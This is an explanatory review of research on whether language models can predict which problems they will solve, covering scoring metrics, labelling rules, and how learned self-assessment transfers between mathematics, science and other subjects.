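# Do language models know which problems they can solve? Self-assessment and its transfer between math and science

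## What it means for a model to judge what it can solve, and how this is measured

Self-assessment of solvability is a model's judgement of whether it will solve a given problem itself, as opposed to whether language models in general would. If the model makes this judgement before writing any solution, it is called a pre-answer judgement. For example, suppose a small language model that can run on a laptop receives a physics question with ten answer options. It can answer the question itself or pass it to a larger model that is more accurate but costs more to run. The sensible choice depends on whether the small model would get this particular question right.

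A model that can accurately judge which problems it can solve wastes less computation and gives fewer confident wrong answers. But no one can train this judgement on every subject the model will be used for, so its usefulness depends largely on whether judgement learned on mathematics still works in physics or biology, and vice versa.

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, tested small open models from the Qwen3 and OLMo2 families, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry, health and physics from MMLU-Pro, a standard exam set. Each model wrote a short analysis of the question and then decided whether to solve it or delegate it, with instructions to delegate if it believed the question needed a more powerful model. Separately, the researchers had the same model attempt the question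 five times and checked its answers. They counted a decision as correct if it agreed with the result of those attempts.

### Judgements that look similar

Post-answer confidence is a model's confidence in an answer it has already given. The distinction between this and a pre-answer judgement goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic that named two probabilities. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "true" when it is shown an answer it has written and asked to mark it true or false. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model would answer a question correctly, as estimated by an extra output that reads only the question. The researchers trained this output mainly on trivia and then tested it on arithmetic, code and math word problems, where it partly transferred.

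A model can judge its own success much better after answering a problem than before. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a probability of success before and after they answered mathematics problems. The chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure rose from 0.61 before to 0.77 after, where guessing would give 0.5. Working through a problem presumably gives the model evidence that the question alone does not. But when Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, followed ten models through long software-repair tasks, only four distinguished success from failure significantly better at the end than at the first step.

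It takes some care to stop a model from solving a problem before it judges whether it can. The prompt in *Beyond Calibration* (2026) includes the instruction "Do not solve it at all". A model that reasons in hidden text before replying may solve the problem anyway, so Barkan and colleagues set the hidden-reasoning allowance to zero on their single-step tasks. In Yang and colleagues' setup, the model writes an analysis before its decision, around 150 tokens for one model on mathematics, which leaves room for partial solving. To check for this, they made trained models state the decision first. Scores hardly changed in the one mathematics setting and fell by four or five points in the two science settings. Some of that drop may come from the unfamiliar format, since the models had learned to write the analysis first.

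It is harder to separate a model's knowledge of itself from its sense of general difficulty. Most small models fail at olympiad problems, so a model could predict its own failures fairly well from how hard a problem looks, without knowing anything about itself. Kadavath and colleagues raised this doubt about their own claim in a footnote. Questions about a model's own chances and another solver's can be worded almost identically. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (2026) asks a model for its own chance of solving a problem in one pass, and replaces "you" with another solver's name to ask about that solver.

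In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained simple predictors of human difficulty and of a model's own success rate, using about 4,000 competition problems with difficulty ratings from real students. The predictors used the model's internal activations from before it produced any output. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate. The activations therefore contain information about both, but human difficulty is easier to extract. For one of the models, GPT-OSS-20B, success rate also became harder to extract as the researchers allowed it more reasoning.

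Testing whether a model's decisions reflect its own ability, and not just how easy the problems are, requires a second solver for comparison. Yang and colleagues used OLMoE, another laboratory's model, and measured its success rate and that of their own Qwen models on 722 programming problems, with 32 attempts each. The trained models' decisions correlated at 0.22 to 0.32 with their own success rates when OLMoE's was held constant, but at only 0.04 to 0.09 with OLMoE's when their own were held constant. This is decent evidence that the decisions reflect something specific to the model, though the correlation with the models' own success rates is modest. The two solvers' success rates also correlate at 0.53 to 0.67, so much of what a model can solve will always overlap with what is easy.

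Other tests use questions that nobody can answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) tested self-knowledge with a set of unanswerable questions, and Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, collected 20 datasets of questions with false premises, missing details or unknown answers. The correct label in such tests depends only on the question, so it is the same for every model. Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, call this property of a question "solvability". Their test set pairs 313 sound mathematics problems with 1,102 versions that lack or contradict an essential fact. Their strongest model, Gemma-4-31B, solved 61% of the sound problems in English. The other 39% are solvable by this definition but beyond the model, which is what matters when deciding whether to delegate a problem to it. Peng,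 Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, distinguish the two cases by training models to give one reply for a contradictory problem and a different one for a problem beyond their capacity.

### Where the labels come from

Researchers score a model's self-assessment by comparing it with a solvability label, a measurement of whether the model can solve the problem. One attempt is a poor measurement because a model picks its words partly at random and may solve a problem on one attempt but fail on the next. So researchers sample several attempts and check each. The share of correct attempts estimates p, the model's chance of success on a single attempt.

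Some studies use the share of correct attempts directly. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question. If 20 were correct, they added 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know" to the training data. But choosing between self-solve and delegate requires a yes or no, so a rule has to turn the attempts into a label. In mathematics, where answers are open-ended, Yang and colleagues label a question self-solve if at least one of five attempts is correct. In science, where questions are multiple-choice, they require at least three correct attempts because a model can guess the right letter.

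If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^5. For three or more successes one adds up the chances of exactly three, four and five. The two rules come far apart for weak problems:

| Chance of success on one attempt (p) | Labelled self-solve if any of five is correct | Labelled self-solve if at least three of five are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
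| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The top row is roughly the accuracy of blind guessing on a question with ten options. Under the lenient rule, a model that guesses blindly would get the label self-solve on about four in ten such questions, which is a good reason to use the strict rule in science. At p = 0.2, a model usually gets the label self-solve under the lenient rule and nearly always gets delegate under the strict one, though in both cases a user who receives a single answer has a 20% chance of getting a correct one.

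Labels are also noisy. Yang and colleagues estimate that measuring an unchanged model twice with five attempts under the lenient rule would change about 5.4% of the labels on their mathematics and coding questions, so no self-assessment can be expected to match the labels perfectly.

### Scoring the judgement

Discrimination is how well a judgement separates the problems a model solves from those it does not. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed success rates. A well-calibrated model solves about 80% of the questions to which it assigns an 80% chance of success. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "sensitivity" for discrimination.

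A model can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. If it solves 70 of 100 questions and states 70% confidence for each, its calibration is perfect, but its confidence doesn't help decide which questions to pass on. If it instead states 99% for the 70 it will solve and 95% for the 30 it will fail, its discrimination is perfect but its calibration is poor, and anyone who believed the stated probabilities would never delegate.

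The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen solved question has a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if two solved questions have scores of 0.9 and 0.6 and two failed ones have 0.7 and 0.3, the solved question has the higher score in three of the four solved-failed pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Halving all the scores would leave AUROC unchanged, since it depends only on their order.

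Kadavath and colleagues measure calibration by sorting predictions into ten equal groups and averaging the gap between stated probability and observed success, which is called expected calibration error. Barkan and colleagues report overconfidence, the average predicted success rate minus the true one. *Blind Spots* (2026), a study of small models on command-line tasks, also reports overconfidence, using the average of five stated probabilities per task. It adds the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), which reflects both calibration and discrimination. Lower Brier scores are better, and always predicting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

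Decisions without probabilities need another measure, and Macro-F1 is the common one. Yang and colleagues explain it with 100 questions, of which the model can solve 60:

| | Model can solve it | Model cannot solve it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides to self-solve | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Decides to delegate | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

For the self-solve choice, precision is the share of self-solve decisions that were right (50 of 70, or 0.71), and recall is the share of solvable questions the model chose to solve (50 of 60, or 0.83). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) expresses it as twice the hits divided by the sum of twice the hits and both kinds of error, which here gives 100 / (100 + 20 + 10) = 0.77. For the delegate choice, the same formula gives 40 / (40 + 10 + 20) =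 0.57. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two F1 scores, 0.67.

Now consider a model that always decides to self-solve. Let s be the share of questions it can solve. Its hits are s, its false self-solve decisions are 1 − s, and it misses no solvable question, so F1 for self-solve is 2s / (2s + 1 − s) = 2s / (1 + s). It never delegates, so F1 for delegate is 0. The average is

Macro-F1 = s / (1 + s).

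With s = 0.7, that is 0.41. The averaging matters because F1 for the self-solve choice alone would be 0.82, which is misleadingly high. A model that always delegates gets (1 − s) / (2 − s), or 0.23 for the same s.

These floors vary with the model and the subject. In science, Yang and colleagues report 0.41 for always self-solving and 0.24 for always delegating with Qwen3-4B, which solves most of the questions. For the weaker OLMo2-7B, the figures are 0.22 and 0.42. Untrained Qwen3-4B scored 0.42 in science, 0.01 more than it would get by always self-solving without reading the question. Its score does not mean that it was right about 42% of the time.

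### Training the judgement and testing it elsewhere

Researchers train a model to assess itself, or extract a self-assessment from it, in three main ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce target outputs, here the correct decision, often preceded by a written rationale. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model generate its own rationale and decision, then rewards it based on a check against a known fact. Yang and colleagues give +1 if the decision matches the solvability label and −1 if it does not. A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, without changing the model itself. It typically computes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it to a probability between 0 and 1.

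SFT and RLVR can change which problems a model solves, so a decision that was right for the original model may be wrong for the trained one. After SFT on bare decisions, for example, Qwen3-4B kept only 13% of its accuracy in mathematics. Yang and colleagues therefore repeat the five attempts with each trained model and score its decisions against the new labels.

An in-domain test uses new questions from the subject used for training. A transfer test uses questions from a different subject, with no further training in between. A transfer score means little without comparisons. Comparing it with the same model's score before training shows whether the model improved. Comparing it with the score of a policy (a trained way of deciding) that learned in the target subject shows how much performance is lost by training in a different subject.

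Macro-F1 should be compared with the score of random decisions at the same delegation rate, since it can rise just because a model delegates more often. When s = 0.7, a model that always self-solves gets 0.41, while one that delegates a random 30% of questions gets 0.50 on average, without having learned anything about any question. If r is the share of questions a random policy keeps, its expected F1 is 2sr / (s + r) for self-solve and 2(1 − s)(1 − r) / (2 − s − r) for delegate. The average of these two scores is highest when r = s, where it equals 0.50 for any s. In the 100-question table, random decisions with the same 30 delegations would score 0.49, compared with the 0.67 achieved.

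On science problems, untrained Qwen3-4B scores 0.42, random decisions score 0.50, and Qwen3-4B trained with RLVR on science scores 0.64. Judgement learned in mathematics has to score above 0.50 on science problems to count as transfer, and that threshold is only 0.14 below the in-domain result.

Random decisions at a matched rate can be too weak a baseline, because a model can beat them just by recognising a problem's source. The mathematics test set mixes grade-school problems (GSM8K), competition problems (MATH500) and much harder problems from the AIME contest, so a model could learn to recognise the AIME style and delegate all of those problems. To test for this, Yang and colleagues shuffled each trained model's decisions within each source, keeping the number of delegations per source the same. Qwen3-4B scored 0.80 with its real decisions and 0.70 with the shuffled ones. All six models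 beat their shuffled versions, by 3 to 10 points, so they do tell questions apart within a source. But most of Qwen3-4B's improvement over blind guessing seems to come from recognising the source, which may help little in another subject.

A change of subject can also affect discrimination and calibration differently. A model may still rank new questions sensibly while its probabilities all shift down. AUROC then stays high, but a cutoff chosen in the old subject sends nearly every question to the stronger solver. A low Macro-F1 after transfer could mean that the model can no longer tell which questions it can solve, or only that the cutoff is in the wrong place, and AUROC helps to distinguish the two.

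The label rules also complicate the comparison between mathematics and science, because Yang and colleagues change the subject, the answer format and the rule at once. A model that had learned perfectly which problems it solves at least once in five tries would predict success too often in science, where the label requires three correct attempts. The researchers did vary the required number of correct attempts within mathematics and found broadly similar scores, so the choice of rule seems to matter little when training and testing use the same one. Those results don't show how much a model's scores fall when it is trained under one rule and tested under the other.

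## What untrained models show: confidence compared across subjects

The simplest way to compare self-assessment across subjects is to measure how well untrained models' confidence tracks their success in each. These models tend to be overconfident. Yang and colleagues gave models a mathematics test set of 490 problems (300 from GSM8K, 100 from MATH500 and 90 from AIME). Each model chose whether to solve or delegate each problem. In a separate run, it attempted every problem once, including those it had chosen to delegate.

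The models came from six families: four with public weights (Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3 and OLMo2) and two accessed through their developers' paid services (GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1). Every model chose to self-solve more often than it succeeded. The Qwen3 models chose to self-solve nearly every time, while the OLMo2 models delegated noticeably more often. Barkan and colleagues also found that every model they tested was overconfident about its chances. Yang and colleagues used only one prompt and don't claim that every prompt would fail.

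### Too many problems, or the wrong ones

The gap between the self-solve rate and the success rate shows that a model attempts too many problems, but not whether it picks the right ones. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 problems and attempts 80. The gap is 20 points no matter which 20 problems it delegates. If it would have failed all 20, each delegation was sensible and the model just needs to delegate more. If it would have solved all 20, its delegations only waste money. Even a model with no gap can choose badly. If it can solve 60 of the 100 problems and attempts 60, it may be attempting as few as 20 of those it can solve.

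One of the models that Yang and colleagues later trained shows how this can happen. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on decisions accompanied by a larger model's rationales. The resulting model could solve 81.8% of the mathematics problems and chose to self-solve 82.4%. The two rates nearly match, but 21% of its decisions were wrong, compared with 18.2% if it had self-solved every problem.

The test is also limited by its single attempt per problem, but over 490 problems the luck of individual attempts mostly averages out, so the overall success rate is fairly accurate. The test provides good evidence of overconfidence in mathematics but little evidence about discrimination or other subjects.

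Yang and colleagues also used labels from five attempts to calculate Macro-F1 in mathematics and science for the six models they later trained. All six scored lower in science. The difference was small for Qwen3-8B (0.49 in mathematics and 0.45 in science) and large for OLMo2-7B (0.74 and 0.55).

These results don't prove that models judge themselves worse in science, because the labels follow different rules in the two subjects and some of the scores carry almost no information. Qwen3-4B, for example, almost never delegated in either subject, so its scores give little basis for comparing its judgement between them.

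OLMo2-7B is more informative, because random decisions at a matched rate would have scored 0.46 in mathematics and 0.49 in science. It beat them by 0.28 in mathematics but only 0.06 in science. However, some of its advantage in mathematics may come from recognising a problem's source. After training, OLMo2-7B scored 0.89 in mathematics, and shuffling its decisions within each source only lowered the score to 0.83. The science questions all come from one exam set, so they probably offer fewer such clues.

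### Stated confidence in 33 models

The broadest comparison across subjects uses post-answer confidence. In March and April 2026, Cacioli (2026, *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*) gave 33 models up to 1,500 questions each from MMLU, a four-option exam set covering 57 subjects. Cacioli asked each model for an answer and then for a confidence from 0 (a pure guess) to 100 (certain), but not for any reasoning. The models' accuracy ranged from 39% for Gemma 3 1B to 95% for Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

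Cacioli sorted the subjects into six groups, drew 250 questions from each, and calculated AUROC for every model in every group. The averages across the 33 models were as follows:

| Subject group | Mean AUROC | Models for which it was the best group | Models for which it was the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 15 | 0 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 7 | 5 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 4 | 9 |
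| Humanities and comprehension | 0.688 | 4 | 4 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 1 | 8 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 2 | 7 |

The applied group includes law, medicine and accounting, and the formal group includes mathematics.

The top and bottom of this ranking are fairly stable. Cacioli redrew the questions at random 500 times, and the applied group came first every time. Formal reasoning ranked in the bottom two 93% of the time and science 92%. Leaving out every combination of model and group with fewer than ten errors hardly changed the averages (0.754 for applied, 0.672 for science and 0.642 for formal reasoning).

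The middle of the ranking is much less certain. After correction for the number of comparisons, the applied group was reliably ahead of every group except factual recall, and no other pair differed reliably. Science and formal reasoning differed by only 0.007. Stated confidence was therefore about equally informative in mathematics and science, though not very informative in either.

The ranking doesn't simply follow difficulty. The models' average accuracy was lowest on the applied questions, at 83%, and highest on the humanities questions, at 92%. Cacioli suggests that an applied question often depends on one specific fact, which a model either has or lacks, while a model can reach a wrong answer to a formal problem through a series of plausible steps. This is a reasonable guess, but Cacioli did not examine the models' internals to test it.

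### What an overall score can hide

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most uneven results. Its AUROC was 0.712 overall and 0.889 in the applied group, but 0.485 in science, slightly worse than guessing. Someone who saw only the overall figure might expect a confidence threshold to catch errors in science, where it would do no better than flagging answers at random.

This example needs care, however, because the run stopped after 981 questions and the model got only seven of the 171 science questions wrong. Cacioli gives a 95% interval of 0.470 to 0.497 for science, which is surprisingly narrow for seven errors. This is probably because all seven had the highest confidence the model ever stated, as did about 97% of its correct answers. In that case, no correct answer would outrank an error, and the 97% that tie with the errors would each count half, giving an AUROC of 0.97 / 2, or 0.485.

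The interval comes from resampling those seven errors, so it can't reflect how a different error would have changed the AUROC. If the model had made one more error and given it very low confidence, AUROC would have risen to about 0.55. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also the most extreme of 33 models, and the most extreme result in a large set is usually partly due to luck.

Such figures can change a lot when the same model is tested again, as happened with Zhipu's GLM-5. Its first run stopped after 598 questions, and Cacioli ran it again three months later. On about 98.5% of those questions, its answers were either correct in both runs or wrong in both. Yet its AUROC in science rose from 0.555 to 0.709, as the number of science errors went from three to four.

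The small number of errors is a problem throughout the study. The 198 combinations of 33 models and six groups have a median of 20 errors each, and 28 have fewer than ten. To check whether a model's strengths and weaknesses were stable, Cacioli randomly split the questions into halves and compared each model's six scores in one half with its six scores in the other. The median correlation was only about 0.16, so the subjects a model did best in on one half of the questions are a poor guide to those it did best in on the other. Overall AUROC was far more stable, with a correlation of 0.87 between halves across models.

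This is harder with stronger models because they make fewer errors. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) describes a check for models that are confident whether or not they are right, and finds that certifying this behavior takes between 35 and 139 errors. More than half of the combinations in the *Atlas* have fewer than 35.

The six groups are also rather loose. A model's AUROC in one subject predicted its AUROC in other subjects of the same group no better than in subjects elsewhere (the average correlation was 0.173 in both cases). Cacioli also ranked the 47 subjects with enough errors individually, with a lower rank meaning better discrimination. Applied subjects had an average rank of 19.6, science subjects 21.1 and formal subjects 28.8, and the applied subjects were not significantly ahead of the other two combined. In this ranking, science looks close to the applied subjects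 and only formal reasoning looks worse, so the low position of science in the group comparison may depend on how Cacioli grouped and sampled the questions.

The second version of the study withdrew several claims from the first. The most serious error involved GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The software could not find a stated confidence in 980 of the model's 1,500 responses and recorded 50 for each of them. Giving right and wrong answers the same value pushed AUROC towards 0.5. The first version reported 0.530 and described this as a distinct kind of failure. On the 518 usable responses, AUROC was 0.800. The correction did not change the ranking of subject groups.

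### Better scores without better doubts

AUROC can rise either because a model has become better at assigning low confidence to its wrong answers or because it has stopped making its most confident errors. To separate the two, Cacioli took the questions that an older model had got wrong with a confidence of at least 70 and checked how its successor handled them.

Google's Gemma 3 27B had an overall AUROC of 0.565, and Gemma 4 31B had 0.771. The newer model correctly answered 83% of the 321 questions that the older one had answered confidently but incorrectly. On the rest, its confidence was only 2.7 points lower than the older model's, so the improvement came mostly from knowing more answers. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 also improved on Opus 4.1, from 0.708 to 0.798, but it corrected only 35% of Opus 4.1's 80 confident errors. On the questions it still got wrong, its confidence was an average of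 7.9 points lower, as expected if its self-assessment had improved.

Differences between subjects could have the same two explanations. A model may have a higher AUROC in law than in physics because it is better at recognizing when its law answers may be wrong, or because its physics errors happen to look convincing. AUROC alone can't distinguish these explanations, and the difference matters to anyone hoping to improve a model's judgement in its weaker subject.

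### Word probabilities and trivia

Science also came out low in a study that measured models' post-answer confidence instead of asking them to state it. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) averaged the probabilities that a model assigned to the words of its own answer, using a log scale so that long answers weren't penalised for their length. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 5,000 open-ended trivia questions from TriviaQA.

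The study measures how much of the uncertainty about an answer's correctness the confidence signal removes:

I(correct; confidence) / H(correct).

H(correct) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an answer is right, and I(correct; confidence) is how much knowing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. The ratio I(correct; confidence)/H(correct) is 0 if confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 if it fully determines correctness. Suppose a model gives half its answers with high confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives the other half with low confidence and gets 20% of them right. It is right half the time overall, so H(correct) is one bit. Knowing the confidence reduces the uncertainty to 0.72 bits, so the ratio is 0.28. If the two accuracies were 67% and 33%, the ratio would be only 0.09.

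Science and technology had the lowest ratio for all four models:

| Model | Science and technology | Next-lowest domain | Highest domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.140 | 0.241 (geography) | 0.350 (sports) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.148 | 0.184 (geography) | 0.303 (pop culture) |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.256 | 0.269 (sports) | 0.331 (pop culture) |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 0.079 | 0.084 (geography) | 0.275 (pop culture) |

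The consistency is notable, but the margin is large only for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and close to zero for Gemma-2. In an earlier version of the study, geography was the lowest domain for Gemma-2. That changed when Cacioli corrected the automatic marking, which had often rejected correct answers because they appeared inside longer sentences. For one model, the original marking had rejected 53% of the answers that human markers judged correct.

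The improved marking still rejects some correct answers. When people checked a sample of responses from seven models, about 18% of those it rejected were correct. Such errors can make confidence look less informative than it is, so a domain could look worse only because its answers are harder to match automatically. The comparison suggests that these models' confidence is less informative about science than about sports or pop culture, but it can't show how science compares with mathematics, because TriviaQA has no mathematics domain.

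### Large differences inside one subject

Results can differ as much between two sets of math problems as between math and another subject. *One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) mainly studies how models change their answers under pressure from other models, but it includes a small test of how well two models' confidence signals separate their right answers from their wrong ones. Each model answered 200 grade-school problems from GSM8K and 200 competition problems from MATH. Qwen2.5-7B's confidence had an AUROC of 0.85 on GSM8K and 0.58 on MATH, while Llama-3.1-8B's had 0.69 and 0.62.

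The drop of 0.27 for Qwen2.5-7B is almost three times the gap between the best and worst subject groups in the *Atlas*. Hu also tested both models on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.89 and Llama-3.1-8B had 0.75. So Qwen2.5-7B's confidence was about as informative in school science as in school mathematics, and much less informative in competition mathematics. For this model, the level of the questions seems to matter more than the subject.

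These figures are rough. Each is the best result from several signals, including stated confidence and word probabilities, so it is somewhat inflated, and the best signal may differ between tests. Hu gives 95% intervals only for GSM8K, and they are wide (0.77 to 0.93 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.56 to 0.80 for Llama-3.1-8B). Llama's small drop between the two sets could easily be chance, while the drop for Qwen2.5-7B is less likely to be.

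A comparison that treats "mathematics" and "science" as single things may not isolate the effect of subject. Moving from GSM8K to university physics changes the subject, the difficulty and usually the answer format, so any of these could be responsible if the model's confidence becomes less accurate.

### Which signal, and when

The choice of signal can also decide which subject looks worse. Yang and colleagues tried a range of signals from untrained models in both subjects. They chose a separate cutoff for each signal, model and subject, using 500 questions from the training set, and then scored the resulting decisions by Macro-F1. A selection of their results:

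| Signal | Qwen3-4B, mathematics | Qwen3-4B, science | OLMo2-7B, mathematics | OLMo2-7B, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before answering: probability of "yes" when asked whether it can answer | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| After one answer: stated confidence | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| After one answer: average probability of its words | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| After five answers: share that agree | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
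| Random decisions | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

No single measure captures how well the models know their own abilities in a subject. Both models' word probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones much better in mathematics than in science. OLMo2-7B's stated confidence works better in science and is close to random in mathematics. Agreement among five answers works well in both subjects, but the model must first solve the problem five times, which defeats much of the purpose of delegating. The pre-answer signal is weak for Qwen3-4B in both subjects and somewhat better for OLMo2-7B in science.

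The format of the question also matters. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 20 models on 524 items and asked them after most answers whether to keep or withdraw the answer. Its six parts cover abilities such as attention and social reasoning, so it can't compare school subjects. But the *Atlas* also tested all 20 models, and the two rankings of the models by how well they separated right from wrong answers had a correlation of 0.00.

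The two tests sometimes disagree sharply about the same model. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers in the keep-or-withdraw test, yet its stated confidence on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.769. Cacioli had originally described the model's confidence as inverted, with more trust in wrong answers than right ones, but retracted this after finding a scoring error. For three Gemma 3 models, decisions to keep or withdraw answers tracked correctness, while stated confidence on MMLU was close to useless. The tests differ in both questions and response format, so it isn't clear which difference causes the disagreement.

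In one part of the battery, a model had to decide how to handle each of 72 items before answering. It could answer directly for full credit if correct, request a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best of the 20 models at withdrawing wrong answers after giving them, yet it answered directly 98.6% of the time. Cacioli takes cases like this as the main evidence that judging an answer and deciding whether to attempt a question are separate abilities.

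The payoffs suggest a simpler explanation. A model that takes a hint can earn at most half credit, so it should answer directly whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being right. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.91 on this part of the test, so it had little reason to ask for help. Across models, the correlation between the two abilities was 0.17, but the 95% interval, from −0.29 to 0.57, is too wide to show whether they are related.

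### Uneven confidence is not failed transfer

Most of these comparisons measure confidence after the model has answered. A model that delegates problems to save computation has to judge before answering, without the evidence it would get from working through the problem. The subjects where post-answer confidence works best may therefore differ from those where pre-answer judgement works best. The pre-answer comparisons between mathematics and science come from Yang and colleagues, whose labels follow different rules in the two subjects.

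None of these comparisons tests a model in one subject after teaching it to judge itself in another. They show that confidence is more informative in some subjects than in others, but not whether learned judgement carries over. Suppose a judgement trained on mathematics has an AUROC of 0.75 there and 0.66 in science. To tell how much of the 0.09 gap comes from changing subject, we need to know how well a judgement trained on science does in science. If it also reaches only 0.66, the change of subject caused no loss, and science is harder to judge. If it reaches 0.80, the change of subject lowered the AUROC by 0.14.

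## Training on other subjects and tasks: when learned confidence carries over

Several research groups have trained models to judge themselves on one kind of question and then tested them on another. They trained on trivia, word problems and exam questions, and tested on medicine, law, code and obscure facts. Most of them trained models to judge their confidence after answering, but the oldest study trained a judgement made before answering.

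### From trivia to arithmetic and code

Kadavath and colleagues trained a 52-billion-parameter model on trivia alone to predict P(IK), its chance of answering a question correctly. They then tested it on arithmetic, writing Python functions, GSM8K and LAMBADA, where a model must supply the last word of a passage. For comparison, they trained a second version on all of these tasks except GSM8K.

| Test | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
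|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The version trained on trivia ranked arithmetic problems nearly as well as the version trained on arithmetic. On code, its AUROC was about halfway between chance and that of the version trained on code. Larger models transferred better than smaller ones. Arithmetic may be an easy case, since sums with longer numbers look harder and usually are, for any model.

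Calibration carried over less well than ranking. The trivia-trained version was mostly underconfident on new tasks. On LAMBADA, almost all its probabilities were low, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always predicting 50%. Even in arithmetic, where its ranking was good, its Brier score was more than four times that of the other version. Using a cutoff chosen on trivia would therefore have led to too many problems being delegated.

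Neither version of the model trained on GSM8K, so it tests transfer for both. Adding three tasks to training raised AUROC from 0.62 to 0.75, which suggests that variety helps, although one of the added tasks was arithmetic, which GSM8K also requires. The extra training also changed the model from mostly underconfident to overconfident on these problems.

P(IK) also responded sensibly to hints, although its training had included none. It generally rose when the researchers added part of a worked solution to a GSM8K problem, and it rose further as they revealed more. Incorrect hints raised it less, and hints from an unrelated problem lowered it. These responses show that the predictor had done more than memorize which topics are difficult.

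The researchers also checked whether P(IK) reflects the model itself or just the difficulty of the question. They compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of them could answer. A's average P(IK) was 0.46 on questions that only A got right and 0.41 on those that only B got right. B's average was 0.48 on questions that only B got right and 0.41 on those that only A got right. So the predictions reflect some self-knowledge, but not much. The test used only trivia questions, so it can't show whether this self-knowledge is the part that transfers to other subjects.

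### From mathematics to obscure facts

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues trained the small open model Qwen3-4B-Instruct only on mathematics and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts.

They first tried putting a required confidence level t in the prompt and rewarding the model for declining to answer when it was less sure than that. This failed, because the model declined about equally often whatever the level was. They then asked it to state a confidence p with each answer, and calculated the reward it would earn on average across all levels from 0 to 1. At each level, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1, and declining earns 2t − 1. If the model answers whenever p is at least t, the average reward is

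R = 2p − p² for a correct answer, and R = −p² for a wrong one.

If a model states confidence p and its true chance of being right is q, its expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p = q. A model with a 30% chance of success averages a reward of 0.09 if it states 30%, and −0.27 if it states 90%. A model that states its true chance averages q², so solving more problems also raises its reward.

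Wu and colleagues compared stated confidence with the output of the critic, a separate network that their training algorithm uses to estimate how much reward an answer will earn. To get the critic's estimates, they trained the model only to answer correctly and recorded the critic's output at the end of each answer. The table compares both signals on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, and on SimpleQA.

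| | Accuracy, BeyondAIME | AUROC, BeyondAIME | Calibration error, BeyondAIME | Accuracy, SimpleQA | AUROC, SimpleQA | Calibration error, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, stated confidence | 29.1% | 0.715 | 0.632 | 6.2% | 0.561 | 0.821 |
| Trained, stated confidence | 39.5% | 0.902 | 0.177 | 5.8% | 0.704 | 0.459 |
| Critic | 38.7% | 0.881 | 0.061 | 3.1% | 0.734 | 0.665 |

Stated confidence became much better at separating right from wrong answers about facts, even though the model's factual knowledge had not improved. The critic ranked answers slightly better than stated confidence did, but its calibration, which was excellent in mathematics, was poor on SimpleQA. Wu and colleagues' claim that the critic generalizes less well therefore holds only for its calibration.

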